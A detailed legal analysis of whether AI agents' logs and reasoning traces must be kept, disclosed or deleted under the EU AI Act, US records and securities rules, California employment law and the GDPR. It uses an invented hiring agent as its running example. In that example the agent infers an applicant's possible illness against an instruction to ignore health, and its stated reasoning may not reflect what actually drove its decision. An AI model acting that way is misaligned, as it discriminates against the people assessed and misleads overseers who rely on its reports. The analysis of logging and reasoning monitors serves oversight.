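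Under Article 18 of the Act, providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. This documentation describes how the system works and how the provider tested it, and doesn't include ordinary records of its daily runs. Novak's log would therefore fall under the six-month rule, while the agent's design description would fall under the ten-year rule. However, Annex IV, which lists the contents of the documentation, includes test logs. If a provider tests its agent on real CVs and files the full logs as evidence, any reasoning traces in them could stay there for ten years, so testing on invented applicants would avoid keeping real people's data that long.

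### Who can inspect the logs

Article 21 requires the provider, on a reasoned request from a competent authority, to show that its system complies with the Act and to give the authority access to the logs the provider controls. Deployers have a separate duty to cooperate with authorities. The authority must treat what it receives as confidential. Novak has no right under Article 21 to see the log, but she could complain to the authority, and she has separate rights under data protection law.

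The European Union also clarified in the Digital Omnibus how bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain information. They can ask the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, for anything "created or maintained" under the Act that they need for their work. The authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body that took up Novak's complaint could use this route to get the hiring agent's event log. Its access to entry 6, where the agent guessed that she might be ill, would depend on whether the reasoning trace is part of the log that the Act requires. If it isn't, the body might still get the entry under its other legal powers.

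The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a broader power over the companies it supervises. It is responsible for most systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company, or group of companies, that developed the model. Article 75a, which the Omnibus added, allows the AI Office to order such a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary to check compliance. This power is not limited to "events", so an order could cover stored reasoning traces. The Office could use it on a model company that sold its own hiring agent, but not on an independent haulage firm that used the agent.

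Providers and deployers that break the logging duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Is a reasoning trace an "event"?

Both readings have some merit. The Act does not define "event" or "log", and no court has applied Article 12 to a reasoning trace because the duty has not yet taken effect.

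The first argument for including the trace is that CEN's draft defines "event" broadly, as a "change of states of any type" or a change in a set of circumstances. Between entries 6 and 8, the hiring agent went from leaning towards rejection to dropping the idea, which sounds like a change of state. The purpose of Article 12 also supports including the trace, because logs are supposed to help people spot risks to fundamental rights, and in the example only the trace reveals one.

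Even if a provider has no duty to make its agent record reasoning, a deployer whose agent records it anyway may have to keep it for six months. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs that the system automatically generates, without referring to Article 12 or its three uses. The wording for providers is slightly tighter, because Article 19 covers "the logs referred to in Article 12(1)", but Article 12(1) is itself very general.

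However, people do not usually call a piece of reasoning an event. They would call saving a draft an event, but the text in entry 6 is a set of thoughts about what to do. The Act deals with reasons for decisions elsewhere, in Article 86, which gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. Even the minimum fields for biometric systems, which legislators singled out for special treatment, include nothing about how the system arrived at a match. Many high-risk systems, such as a conventional credit-scoring model, write no reasoning at all, so a logging duty that applies to every high-risk system is unlikely to depend on it.

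Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not give customers raw reasoning traces, so a duty to record them would keep these companies' models out of high-risk agents unless they changed their terms. Providers might object that they cannot log what they cannot get, but the law can require suppliers to change their terms. Under Article 25(4), as the European Union amended it in 2026, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access needed for compliance. The Omnibus also added fines for breaking this duty. If Article 12 required reasoning traces, providers could use Article 25(4) to press for them.

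### What the draft standards add

Standards could settle part of the question in practice. Providers do not have to follow them, but if the EU cites a standard for the Act in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. Two logging standards are under development. CEN's European standard builds on an international one, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date, which would leave providers about six months before the first deadline.

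ISO/IEC's 2025 draft lists inputs, outputs, errors, annotations and decisions as possible contents of a log, and describes decisions as discrete choices or actions. The list doesn't include reasoning text, although "annotations" could cover notes that help to explain a system's behaviour. The draft also names communication between a system and its components as a possible source of log entries, which fits tool calls well. CEN's examples of events, which include changes in sensor readings, accuracy, security status and data quality, are further from reasoning.

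Both drafts limit the provider's choice of which events to log. The ISO/IEC draft makes risk the main test, which providers must consider when deciding which events to detect and which to log. In the CEN draft, traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct enough of how a system was functioning to check that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For the hiring agent, the model's version, the tool calls and the final status would provide most of the information needed for these checks. They would show that the agent took only permitted actions, but not whether it followed the instruction to ignore health.

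As currently written, Article 12 requires a high-risk agent's log to contain enough information to identify that particular system's serious risks, but it probably does not require every such agent to record its full reasoning. If a provider knows that its hiring agent may draw conclusions about applicants' health, and the event log would not show this, the provider needs to record more.

That need not be the trace itself. ISO/IEC includes the detection of unwanted bias among the triggers for a log entry. A second model could read the hiring agent's reasoning during the run and write "possible health inference, 09:14:21" to the event log, leaving out the words about cancer. The provider would need access to readable reasoning, or the model company would have to run the check. The second model would also have to be good at recognising paraphrases, which simple filters mostly missed in the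 tests described earlier. The entry would still record that the agent had inferred something about Novak's health, so the firm could not treat it as harmless metadata.

If a deployer already stores readable traces or summaries from a high-risk agent, it would be risky to assume that the six-month rule doesn't cover them, because Article 26(6) is worded broadly. It would be equally risky to keep every sensitive detail in them without checking whether data protection law allows it. Providers that leave reasoning out of their logs should write down why. ISO/IEC's draft requires the technical documentation to justify both the criteria for logging events and any limits adopted for privacy, and the AI Act requires providers to keep that documentation for ten years.

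## Which other laws make these logs official or business records?

Even if an agent falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, its owner may have to keep some of the text it produces. Governments, securities firms and employers have other record-keeping duties, most of which predate language models. These duties depend mainly on a document's content rather than its format, and also on what the organisation did with it. Two logs from the same agent can therefore differ in status if someone acted on one and ignored the other.

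None of these rules mentions reasoning traces, so applying them to an agent's reasoning is again an argument by analogy.

### The US National Archives memo

The US government had more than 3.4 million AI users in May 2026, according to an official cited in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. Under the Federal Records Act, their agencies must decide which of the resulting text to keep. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives, which regulates federal record-keeping, sent them a memo on the question, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (AC 11.2026).

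The Act's definition of a record has two parts. An agency must have made or received the information in connection with public business. It must also have preserved the information, or the information must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the agency did or because the content itself is valuable. Using an AI platform therefore doesn't create a federal record automatically. According to the National Archives, the answer depends on circumstances such as whether the agency:

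- used the material in official business
- relied on it in making a decision
- circulated it to others
- integrated it into its own systems
- controlled it
- has another business or legal reason to keep it

The memo gives these factors no weights, and each agency has the main responsibility for applying them.

Two scenarios in the memo concern audit trails, meaning logs of what people asked an AI system and what it returned. In one, an employee exploring topics for a white paper switches on the audit trail in case she needs to revisit her early research. She then changes the focus of her assignment and never uses, shares or saves the results in an agency system. Her log is probably not a record. In the other, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. Its security department suspects an employee of misusing resources, extracts that person's log for a specific period and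 uses it in an investigation. The extracted log becomes a federal record, and the agency's filing rules require it to go into the case file.

So a log can become a record long after the software wrote it. An agency that deletes its logs every 30 days may have nothing left to extract when suspicion arises, and the memo includes no instruction to keep every log in case that happens.

According to the National Archives, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that ChatGPT or Claude generates and the platform passively retains, unless the agency downloads or otherwise captures it and uses it for official purposes. By analogy, a raw reasoning trace that only the model company can read would probably not be a record the agency had received. A readable summary in the agency's own database would be a much stronger candidate. But this reasoning applies only to what an agency receives.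 A prompt that an employee writes is arguably something the agency has "made", wherever it is stored.

Agencies can destroy some records early, but only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Transitory records are those an agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for meeting financial or legal obligations. It can destroy them when it no longer needs them. Intermediary records are used to create a later record, and the agency can destroy them once the later record exists. Other records follow the usual schedule for the finished product, so an AI-written email follows the schedule for emails.

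### Applying the memo to an agent that acts

The memo lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarising documents, drafting, transcribing or summarising meetings, and revising text. In each, a person prompts a tool and then decides what to do with the result. The memo has no example of an AI system that makes and carries out a decision, but the National Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

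If a federal agency had used the invented hiring agent to screen Jana Novak, the status change in entry 9 and the final report in entry 10 would almost certainly be records, because both document official business and are in the agency's systems. The reasoning in entries 6 and 8 would be harder to classify.

The memo excludes rough notes that nobody circulates or relies on to make a decision, and some uncirculated preliminary drafts. No employee read entry 6, the guess about cancer, which looks like a rough note, or the rejection email that the agent saved and deleted, which looks like a preliminary draft.

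But the exclusion for personal notes assumes that someone keeps them for their own convenience, for example to refresh their memory. The agent wrote entry 8 to decide what to do, and acted on it five seconds later. The agency therefore relied on entry 8, if an agency relies on reasoning when its software acts on it. If only a person can rely on reasoning, the agency could make thousands of hiring decisions without anyone relying on the reasoning behind them. That would fit badly with a statute that requires agencies to document their decisions, and with the memo's instruction that their policies protect the rights of people affected. The better reading is that a stored trace can be a record when an agent acts on it without human review.

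One of the memo's examples supports this reading. An agency may decide that staff who use AI to search for documents must keep their prompts in the case file, because the agency may later have to explain its search to a court. An agency that expects to explain why it turned down an applicant has a similar reason to keep the log of that decision.

Even so, the agency might not have to keep the trace for long. It could argue that entries 6 and 8 are intermediary records, used to create the report in entry 10, and delete them as soon as the report exists. The memo's wording makes that argument plausible. Deleting these entries would also remove the guess about Novak's health. If the agency instead treated the trace as part of the hiring file, the schedule for that file would apply.

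### Can agencies avoid scrutiny by not creating records?

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) raise the main objection to the memo in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, an article on the legal site Just Security. They argue that agencies effectively shield their decision-making from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions.

The memo leaves room for an official to ask a chatbot which regulations to repeal, read the answer on the screen and act on it without saving anything. The materials that the National Archives considers likely records include outputs that an agency has both saved in its own system and used for official business, but this official used the output without saving it.

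The memo also contains a partial reply. The Act requires agencies to make records that adequately document their decisions, as well as to keep the records they have. The National Archives repeats that duty and tells agencies that their policies must allow proper scrutiny by Congress and must document substantive decisions, including those made orally. Material can also be "appropriate for preservation" even if no one has saved it. There is a practical case for leaving out abandoned queries, since keeping all of them for millions of users would create a large store of text with little value as evidence.

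This reply is more convincing about the decision than about the AI's part in it, because the official could satisfy the duty by writing a memo afterwards that gives respectable reasons and doesn't mention the chatbot. The objection is even stronger for an agent, because there may be no official who knows the reasons and could write them down later.

Other record laws may apply more broadly. In a letter to President Trump about reports that he had consulted the chatbot Grok on Venezuela, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) argued that under the Presidential Records Act, White House prompts and outputs belong to the United States and must be preserved. The definition they quoted covers material that the president and his advisers create or receive in their official work. Unlike the Federal Records Act's definition, it doesn't depend on whether the material is appropriate for preservation.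 The letter is the position of one party's members, and no court has ruled on it. At the state level, the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* advises that North Carolina's retention requirements will apply to AI-generated records and to records of prompts.

### Requests for officials' AI logs

Freedom-of-information laws let the public request information held by government bodies. Media lawyer Steve Zansberg surveys the American disputes in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). As of September 2026, no court had published a decision applying these laws to officials' exchanges with chatbots. Zansberg expects courts to follow the same two steps they used for emails and text messages. They first decide whether the material is a public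 or agency record, and if it is, they decide whether an exemption allows the government to withhold it.

Some public bodies have released chatbot logs. Texas's transportation department produced many conversations between its employees and ChatGPT. In Washington state, journalists used the public records law to show that half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham came word for word from ChatGPT.

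In *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*, the campaign group Democracy Forward explains that it asked agencies for documents including the inputs and outputs of their AI systems. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) refused. According to Harper, who writes on government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, HUD withheld more than 100 documents about how a team there used AI to pick out regulations to change or eliminate. HUD claimed that prompts and "deliberative AI input" were covered by the deliberative process privilege, which protects candid discussion among officials before they reach a decision. For some documents, it also cited a privilege for presidential communications. Harper says that HUD had no apparent precedent for this and warns that any policy involving an algorithm could escape scrutiny.

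HUD's argument would fit a reasoning trace even better than a prompt, because a trace is written before the answer and often weighs options. But the privilege exists so that staff will speak frankly without fearing publication, and the prospect of publication does not affect what a model writes in the same way. The privilege also does not generally protect the reasons for a final decision. If an agent both decides and acts, a requester could argue that the last part of its trace contains those reasons.

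A pending lawsuit over a request for records of senior Pentagon officials' use of AI tools may produce a ruling. The news organisation The War Horse made the request, and Democracy Defenders Fund announced the suit in *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026).

The UK's information regulator, the ICO, has taken a clearer position. Under its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the Freedom of Information Act covers both the information staff generate with AI for work and their prompts. If the tool keeps past conversations, they count as recorded information, and the authority must search them when it receives a relevant request. The ICO also tells authorities to move official material from such tools into their own record systems and set suitable retention periods. The US memo treats similar text on an outside platform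 as something an agency may never have received. The UK guidance concerns what an authority holds, whereas the US memo concerns what an agency must preserve. Even so, a British authority could not safely ignore an agent's readable trace just because it was in a vendor's account.

The best-known British request, from January 2025, was for the whole ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. In its *Response* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it because of the cost. An export from ChatGPT includes a readable file of the conversations and a file of metadata in JSON, a format meant for software. The department said that converting the JSON file and separating official from personal use would exceed the limit of £600, or 24 hours' work. It offered to consider a request for a plain-text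 copy of Kyle's official prompts and the replies.

City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that New Scientist obtained Kyle's questions about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In April 2025, however, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology confirmed that it had other ministers' exchanges with AI but withheld them. It also refused a request covering all government ministers because of the cost of searching, and suggested that the requester name a chatbot, a minister and a range of dates.

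Agent logs would make the cost problem worse because they are often stored as JSON, and a single run can mix official work with irrelevant emails and personal details from a mailbox search. Someone who wants to know why an agent rejected an application would do better to ask for a readable record of that run than for the agent's entire history.

### Securities firms

Financial record rules specify in more detail how long records must be kept and how they must be stored. In the United States, the main regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerage firms also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC oversees.

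SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokerage firms to keep the business communications they send and receive, including internal ones, for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. The same requirement applies to the memorandum a firm must make of each customer order, with its terms and times. Firms must keep ledgers and certain other core records for six years, which is also FINRA's default when its rules require a record but set no period. A separate SEC rule generally requires investment advisers to keep records for five years, including records of orders and written communications about their recommendations and advice.

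An email that an agent sends to a client is a communication of the firm, just as if an employee had written it. FINRA has said its rules on public communications can apply to a chatbot's messages. If an agent places a trade through a tool call, the firm must still have a proper memorandum of the order, and the event log may contain the necessary details. The status of messages between two agents is less certain, but they could resemble internal memos if they concern the firm's business.

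A reasoning trace does not fit the word "communication" well. The model does not send it to a client or a colleague, and it most resembles a broker's private thinking. A firm that never sees the trace has a good argument that the communications rule does not cover it. That argument is weaker if a supervisor receives a summary of the reasoning, or if one agent passes its reasoning to another to explain a recommended trade. The trace might also qualify as a different type of required record, such as when the firm uses it as the only record of an order's terms.

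The SEC has fined many firms whose staff discussed business on personal messaging apps that the firms did not archive. An employee who used a personal AI agent for client work could similarly leave business communications where the firm could not retrieve them.

The rules also cover how brokerage firms store these records electronically. Until 2023, firms had to use a form that no one could rewrite or erase. They can now instead use a system that tracks every change and deletion, with times, and lets them recreate the original. Either way, the firm must be able to produce the record in a form people can read. An encrypted reasoning block would not meet that requirement if the reasoning were a required record. Putting whole agent logs into unerasable storage to be safe creates a different risk, because the firm cannot later remove a client's medical details that the agent happened to write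 down.

In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make their results hard to trace or explain. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI more broadly, it described storing prompt and output logs and recording which model version a firm used. These suggestions concern supervision and create no new legal duties. A cautious firm would keep a detailed event log in response, but FINRA did not tell firms to retain the full reasoning text.

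### California's four-year rule for employers

California's employment regulation comes closest to naming agent logs. Since 1 October 2025, section 11013(c) of title 2 of the California Code of Regulations has included "automated-decision system data" among the personnel records that employers must preserve for four years after making the record or taking the personnel action involved, whichever is later. The underlying law generally applies to employers with at least five employees.

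The regulation defines an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a person make one. The system's data include its inputs and the results of its use, as well as data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. Being considered for a job counts as an employment benefit, so a tool that screens CVs meets the definition.

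If the haulage firm were hiring in California, its agent would be such a system. Novak's CV and emails are data that the agent used, and the change to "reserve list" is data that resulted. The agent's assessment also used the manager's wish for reliable cover, which the agent loaded from memory in entry 3. Entries 6 and 8 are harder to exclude than they would be under the securities rules, because the regulation covers data rather than communications. The agent produced both entries while assessing whether Novak should progress, so on the ordinary meaning of the words, the stored entries are data resulting from the system's use.

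An employer that deleted entry 6 after a month would be taking a considerable risk. It could argue that "resulting from" covers only the system's outcome, such as a score or a recommendation, and not its intermediate text. That reading is possible, but it would exclude the material most likely to reveal discrimination, which the regulation exists to prevent.

The duty covers records that an employer makes or keeps. It doesn't clearly require a firm to switch on reasoning summaries or obtain a raw trace that its supplier refuses to provide. If the firm does have a readable trace, the four-year period for keeping it may start later than the firm expects. For example, if the firm left Novak on the reserve list for two months and then rejected her, the four years for records connected with the rejection would run from the date of the rejection.

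An employer would still have this problem if it bought the AI agent from a recruitment company. California treats a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, in the legal sense of a representative, and also as an employer itself. Both companies could therefore have records to keep, and neither should rely on a copy that a model company keeps for 30 days.

| Regime | Material covered | Period | Is reasoning text named? |
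|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Records Act | Information that an agency makes or receives in public business and keeps, or should keep, for its value as evidence or information | Depends on the approved schedule; some records can go as soon as a later record replaces them | No |
| SEC rule for brokerage firms | Business communications and order memoranda | At least 3 years | No |
| SEC and FINRA rules for brokerage firms | Ledgers and certain other core records; FINRA records with no stated period | At least 6 years | No |
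| SEC rule for investment advisers | Orders and communications about advice, among other records | Generally 5 years | No |
| California employment regulation | Personnel records, including automated-decision system data | 4 years from the record or the personnel action, whichever is later | No, but "data" is broad enough to cover a stored trace |

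## What does data protection law require of stored traces?

California's employment regulation requires employers to keep an agent's stored data. But under the GDPR, a company needs a reason to store each piece of personal data and must delete it when that reason no longer applies. People described in a log also have rights over it, so Jana Novak can ask the haulage firm what its hiring agent wrote about her. A company that breaches the GDPR's main principles can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

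The rulings discussed here, all from the EU's Court of Justice, concern bank records, exam scripts and credit scores, so they apply to a language model's reasoning traces only by analogy. The most detailed official guidance is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. It suggests asking first what the law would require if an office assistant did the same job, and then what the agent changes. One large change with the hiring agent is that passing thoughts an assistant would not have written down are now stored in a file.

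### Who is responsible, and on what legal basis?

The haulage firm is the controller, and the AEPD would treat an outside language model that receives Novak's data for the screening as a processor. If the firm bought the agent as finished software and the vendor keeps Novak's log to meet its own duty under the AI Act, the vendor is no longer acting only on the firm's instructions. It is probably a controller for that copy, and Novak could send it a request directly.

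Storing a log is a different use of data from screening an applicant, so it needs its own legal basis. Two of the bases in Article 6 are realistic.

The first is a legal obligation, which must come from EU law or the law of a member state, so California's four-year rule and the SEC's record rules would not count. According to Crowell & Moring's *Processing of Personal Data That May Indirectly Reveal Sensitive Information* (2022), the Court of Justice also requires such a law to serve a public interest and to be proportionate. The AI Act's logging duties should pass that test. They don't apply yet, though, and once they do, they will justify storing only what the Act requires.

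Until then, and for anything extra, the firm has to rely on its legitimate interests. It must identify the interest, show that storing the data is necessary for it, and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. The AEPD accepts this basis for necessary and proportionate cybersecurity work. Finding out why an agent sent a rejection to the wrong person should also qualify, but keeping a guess about cancer in case a developer finds it useful almost certainly would not. Consent is a poor alternative because a job applicant is hardly free to refuse.

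The choice of basis also affects Novak's rights. If the firm relies on legitimate interests, she can object under Article 21, and the firm must stop unless it has compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims. She has no such right when the firm relies on a legal obligation.

### Is a wrong guess about illness still health data?

Article 9 prohibits the use of several kinds of sensitive data, including data about health and trade union membership, unless an exception applies. Entry 6 of the hiring log contains only a guess about someone's health, which may be wrong, but the Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly enough to cover it.

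The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required some people to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online with details of each person's spouse or partner. Readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The Court held that data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information fall under Article 9 of the GDPR. In *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the law firm Matheson interprets the ruling as covering health and union membership too.

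That case was about deductions that would usually be correct. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), a 2023 case about tracking people's visits to other websites, the Court held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. In 2024, it held in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23) that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though customers may be buying for someone else.

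These rulings leave the firm little room to argue that entry 6 is not health data. The agent's "possibly" and "maybe" don't help the firm's case, nor does its instruction to ignore health. That makes sense, because an applicant whom the agent wrongly takes for a cancer patient can lose the job as easily as one who has cancer.

Under the broad reading, if a possible inference were enough, nearly all recruitment data would need an Article 9 exception, because almost any CV lets a reader guess something about health, religion or family. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether Article 9 covers a fourteen-month gap on its own, but it clearly covers Entry 6, because the agent drew the conclusion and the firm's software stored it.

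Navaie, an engineering professor writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of an agent asked to book a doctor's appointment. The agent notices a discharge note that mentions diabetes and labels the mailbox "endocrinology". It then finds a clash with a union organising meeting and negotiates a new time with the people attending. Navaie treats the label as a health inference that can trigger Article 9. By the same logic, a trace containing "user is probably a union member" would be special-category data even if the user was a journalist covering the meeting.

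The firm therefore needs an Article 9 exception as well as a legal basis to store entry 6. Novak has not given explicit consent. The exception for employment law covers duties such as adapting a workplace for a disabled employee, and it would be hard to apply to a guess that the firm told its agent not to make. The AI Act allows the use of sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, as Fazlioglu notes in a comparison of the two laws for the IAPP. The Act's logging articles contain no such permission. The most useful exception is the one for legal claims, which would let the firm keep entry 6 as evidence if Novak complained.

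Regulators may be more lenient about sensitive data that a company collects by accident. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national regulators, raised this possibility in draft guidelines on web scraping, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026. According to Europrivacy, the EDPB suggests that a ruling on search engines, *GC and Others* (C-136/17), may help a controller that acts within its powers and capabilities and takes measures to prevent such collection. It also says that there is no general exemption from Article 9.

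By analogy, this argument fits the hospital email, which the agent found while searching a mailbox, much better than the guess, which the agent produced itself. The firm would also have to show that it took serious precautions. Instructing the agent not to write down personal data might not be enough, because such instructions achieved little in some of the tests described earlier.

### How much can the firm store, and for how long?

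Purpose limitation means the firm can't collect logs to investigate faults and then freely use them for something else, such as ranking next year's applicants. The recruiters need protection as well as the applicants. The AEPD regards logs as a safeguard when they make an agent's actions traceable, but warns that they can become "hyper-surveillance" of the employees who use the agent. It also points out that if several departments share one language model, the model's logs can combine information about a person from unrelated dealings.

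The AEPD's guidance on minimisation calls for detailed records in some parts of a system and minimal storage in others. For traceability, it recommends recording the information that all reasoning processes handle, the sources they consult and the services they use. It also recommends a selective "no log" policy or zero data retention. A shared component, such as the language model, should store little more than where a request came from and what type it was. The controller can record the content in a separate log for each activity, under its own rules, which leaves one managed copy rather than several unmanaged ones.

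The controller still has to decide how much to keep in its copy. The AEPD advises organisations to collect the information essential for adequate traceability and security, replace names with codes, and set different deletion dates for different categories of data. It does not say that the full reasoning text is essential.

| Part of the log | Basis for storing it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
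| Times, tool calls and status changes | Legitimate interest now, legal obligation once the AI Act's duties apply | Choosing a deletion date |
| CV and emails copied into the log | The same, if a reference to the original file would not do | Duplicates, and a hospital appointment |
| Memory note about colleagues on long leave (entry 3) | Hard to find one | It concerns other people, and perhaps their health |
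| Guess about Novak's illness (entry 6) | None that is secure before a legal claim is in prospect | Article 9 |
| Comparison of experience (entry 8) | Legitimate interest, perhaps legal obligation | Hard to understand without entry 6 |

The firm must tell applicants who receives such data and how long it will keep them, or how it will decide that. It must also protect the log in proportion to the risk, so people who maintain the software shouldn't be able to browse entry 6. If an outsider gains access to the log, the firm generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator.

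Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis, before high-risk uses of data. The AEPD does not think every agent needs one. An agent that books hotels may not, but a hiring agent almost certainly does, because Article 35 specifically covers systematic, automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects on them. A good assessment would cover what the agent might write down about applicants as well as what it might decide.

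### Can Novak demand the trace?

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a controller holds about them. The closest precedent on logs is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Pankki S* (2023). An employee of a Finnish bank, who was also its customer, learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data in 2013. After the bank dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank explained that its auditors had been checking for a conflict of interest, but refused to name them.

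According to Mondaq's *EU Court of Justice on the Right of Access for Data Subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations but had no general right to the employees' names. The Court said a person can get the names only if they are essential for exercising GDPR rights effectively, and a court or regulator must take the employees' own rights into account.

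By analogy, Novak can find out that the agent opened her CV at 09:14:09 and searched the mailbox six seconds later, and for what purpose. The agent has no privacy to protect, but the recruiter who started the run does.

*Pankki S* does not settle whether Novak can also read entries 6 and 8. The firm could cite *YS and Others* (C-141/12), in which the Court held in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts in it were. The firm could argue that a trace is the same kind of analysis. Novak would cite *Nowak* (C-434/16), in which the Court held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. Entry 6 is much more like an examiner's comment, because it assesses a particular person and would affect her.

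A 2023 ruling about the credit agency CRIF (C-487/21) also helps Novak. The Court held that a "copy" must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, which can mean providing extracts or whole documents if the person needs them to understand the data. It added that context is essential where a company generates data from other data, or where missing information reveals something about a person. A suspected illness inferred from a gap in a CV fits both descriptions. The firm would probably have to give Novak both entries and remove the note about her would-be colleagues' leave.

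She wouldn't have to say why she wanted them. In another 2023 case, *FT v DW* (C-307/22), the Court held that a patient could demand a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted it for a possible claim against the dentist.

A firm that holds only an encrypted reasoning block can't provide an intelligible copy of it. A processor must help the controller answer access requests, so the firm could ask the model company for the text. The model company would probably object that raw reasoning is a trade secret, and no court has settled that dispute. The firm normally has a month to answer the request, but it would be wise to ask the model company for the text on the first day, before the company deletes its copy.

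### Does removing her name change anything?

Entry 6 doesn't name Novak, and a firm might hope that the GDPR wouldn't apply to the data if it sent the model company only "application 0417". The Court considered a similar idea in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

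The Court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The data remain personal for the organisation that has the key. That organisation must tell people about the recipient when it collects their data, because the test at that point is whether the organisation itself can identify them. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way.

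So entry 6 remains Novak's personal data for the haulage firm, even without her name. Whether it is also personal data for the model company depends on what else that company received. A CV that lists six years of employers and dates will often identify its owner without a name, and the agent also read her emails. Replacing names with codes is still a useful security measure, but it will rarely take a model company outside the GDPR when the agent works through mailboxes.

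### Is the trace an explanation?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about a person that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. When a company makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The hiring agent put Novak on the reserve list by itself, which can count as an automated decision even if a recruiter makes the final choice later. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court held in 2023 that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. A recruiter who simply works down the agent's list would therefore not take the firm's process outside Article 22 of the GDPR. For human review to count, the AEPD looks for a reviewer with the authority, information and time to change the result. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #18* (2024) suggests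 that proper human oversight under the AI Act may also take a decision outside Article 22.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), from February 2025, explains what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

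A firm that sent Novak only the agent's trace could fail this test in two ways. A real trace can run to many pages of false starts, which is close to the step-by-step description that the Court rejected. More seriously, the trace may be unfaithful. If the suspicion of illness still influenced the agent, entry 8 does not describe what the agent actually applied to her data.

The firm could do better by running the application again without the career gap and the hospital email to see whether Novak gets an interview. It could repeat the test several times, because agents do not always behave the same way twice. The results would be close to the explanation the Court had in mind, and they wouldn't depend on believing the trace. The firm could still use the trace to choose which details to remove.

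Trade secrets can limit this right but don't cancel it. The Court held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. If the firm or its model supplier claimed that the agent's reasoning was confidential, Novak could ask a regulator to read it.

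### Erasure, and the supposed conflict with the AI Act

Under Article 17, Novak can ask the firm to erase data that it no longer needs, that it processed unlawfully, or to which she has successfully objected. Two exceptions in Article 17(3) matter for logs. The firm can refuse to the extent that EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or to the extent that it needs the data to bring or defend legal claims. Both exceptions depend on necessity, so the firm can't keep every trace indefinitely just because any applicant might sue.

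Fazlioglu argues that personal data in the logs required by the AI Act may complicate rights such as access and erasure. For an ordinary event log, though, the Act's duty to keep the log mostly doesn't conflict with the GDPR's duty to delete personal data. Once the Act's duty applies, the firm is legally obliged to keep the log for six months. That obligation is a lawful basis for storing it under the GDPR, and Article 17(3) blocks a request to erase it early. After the six months, the firm must delete the log unless it has another lawful basis for keeping it.

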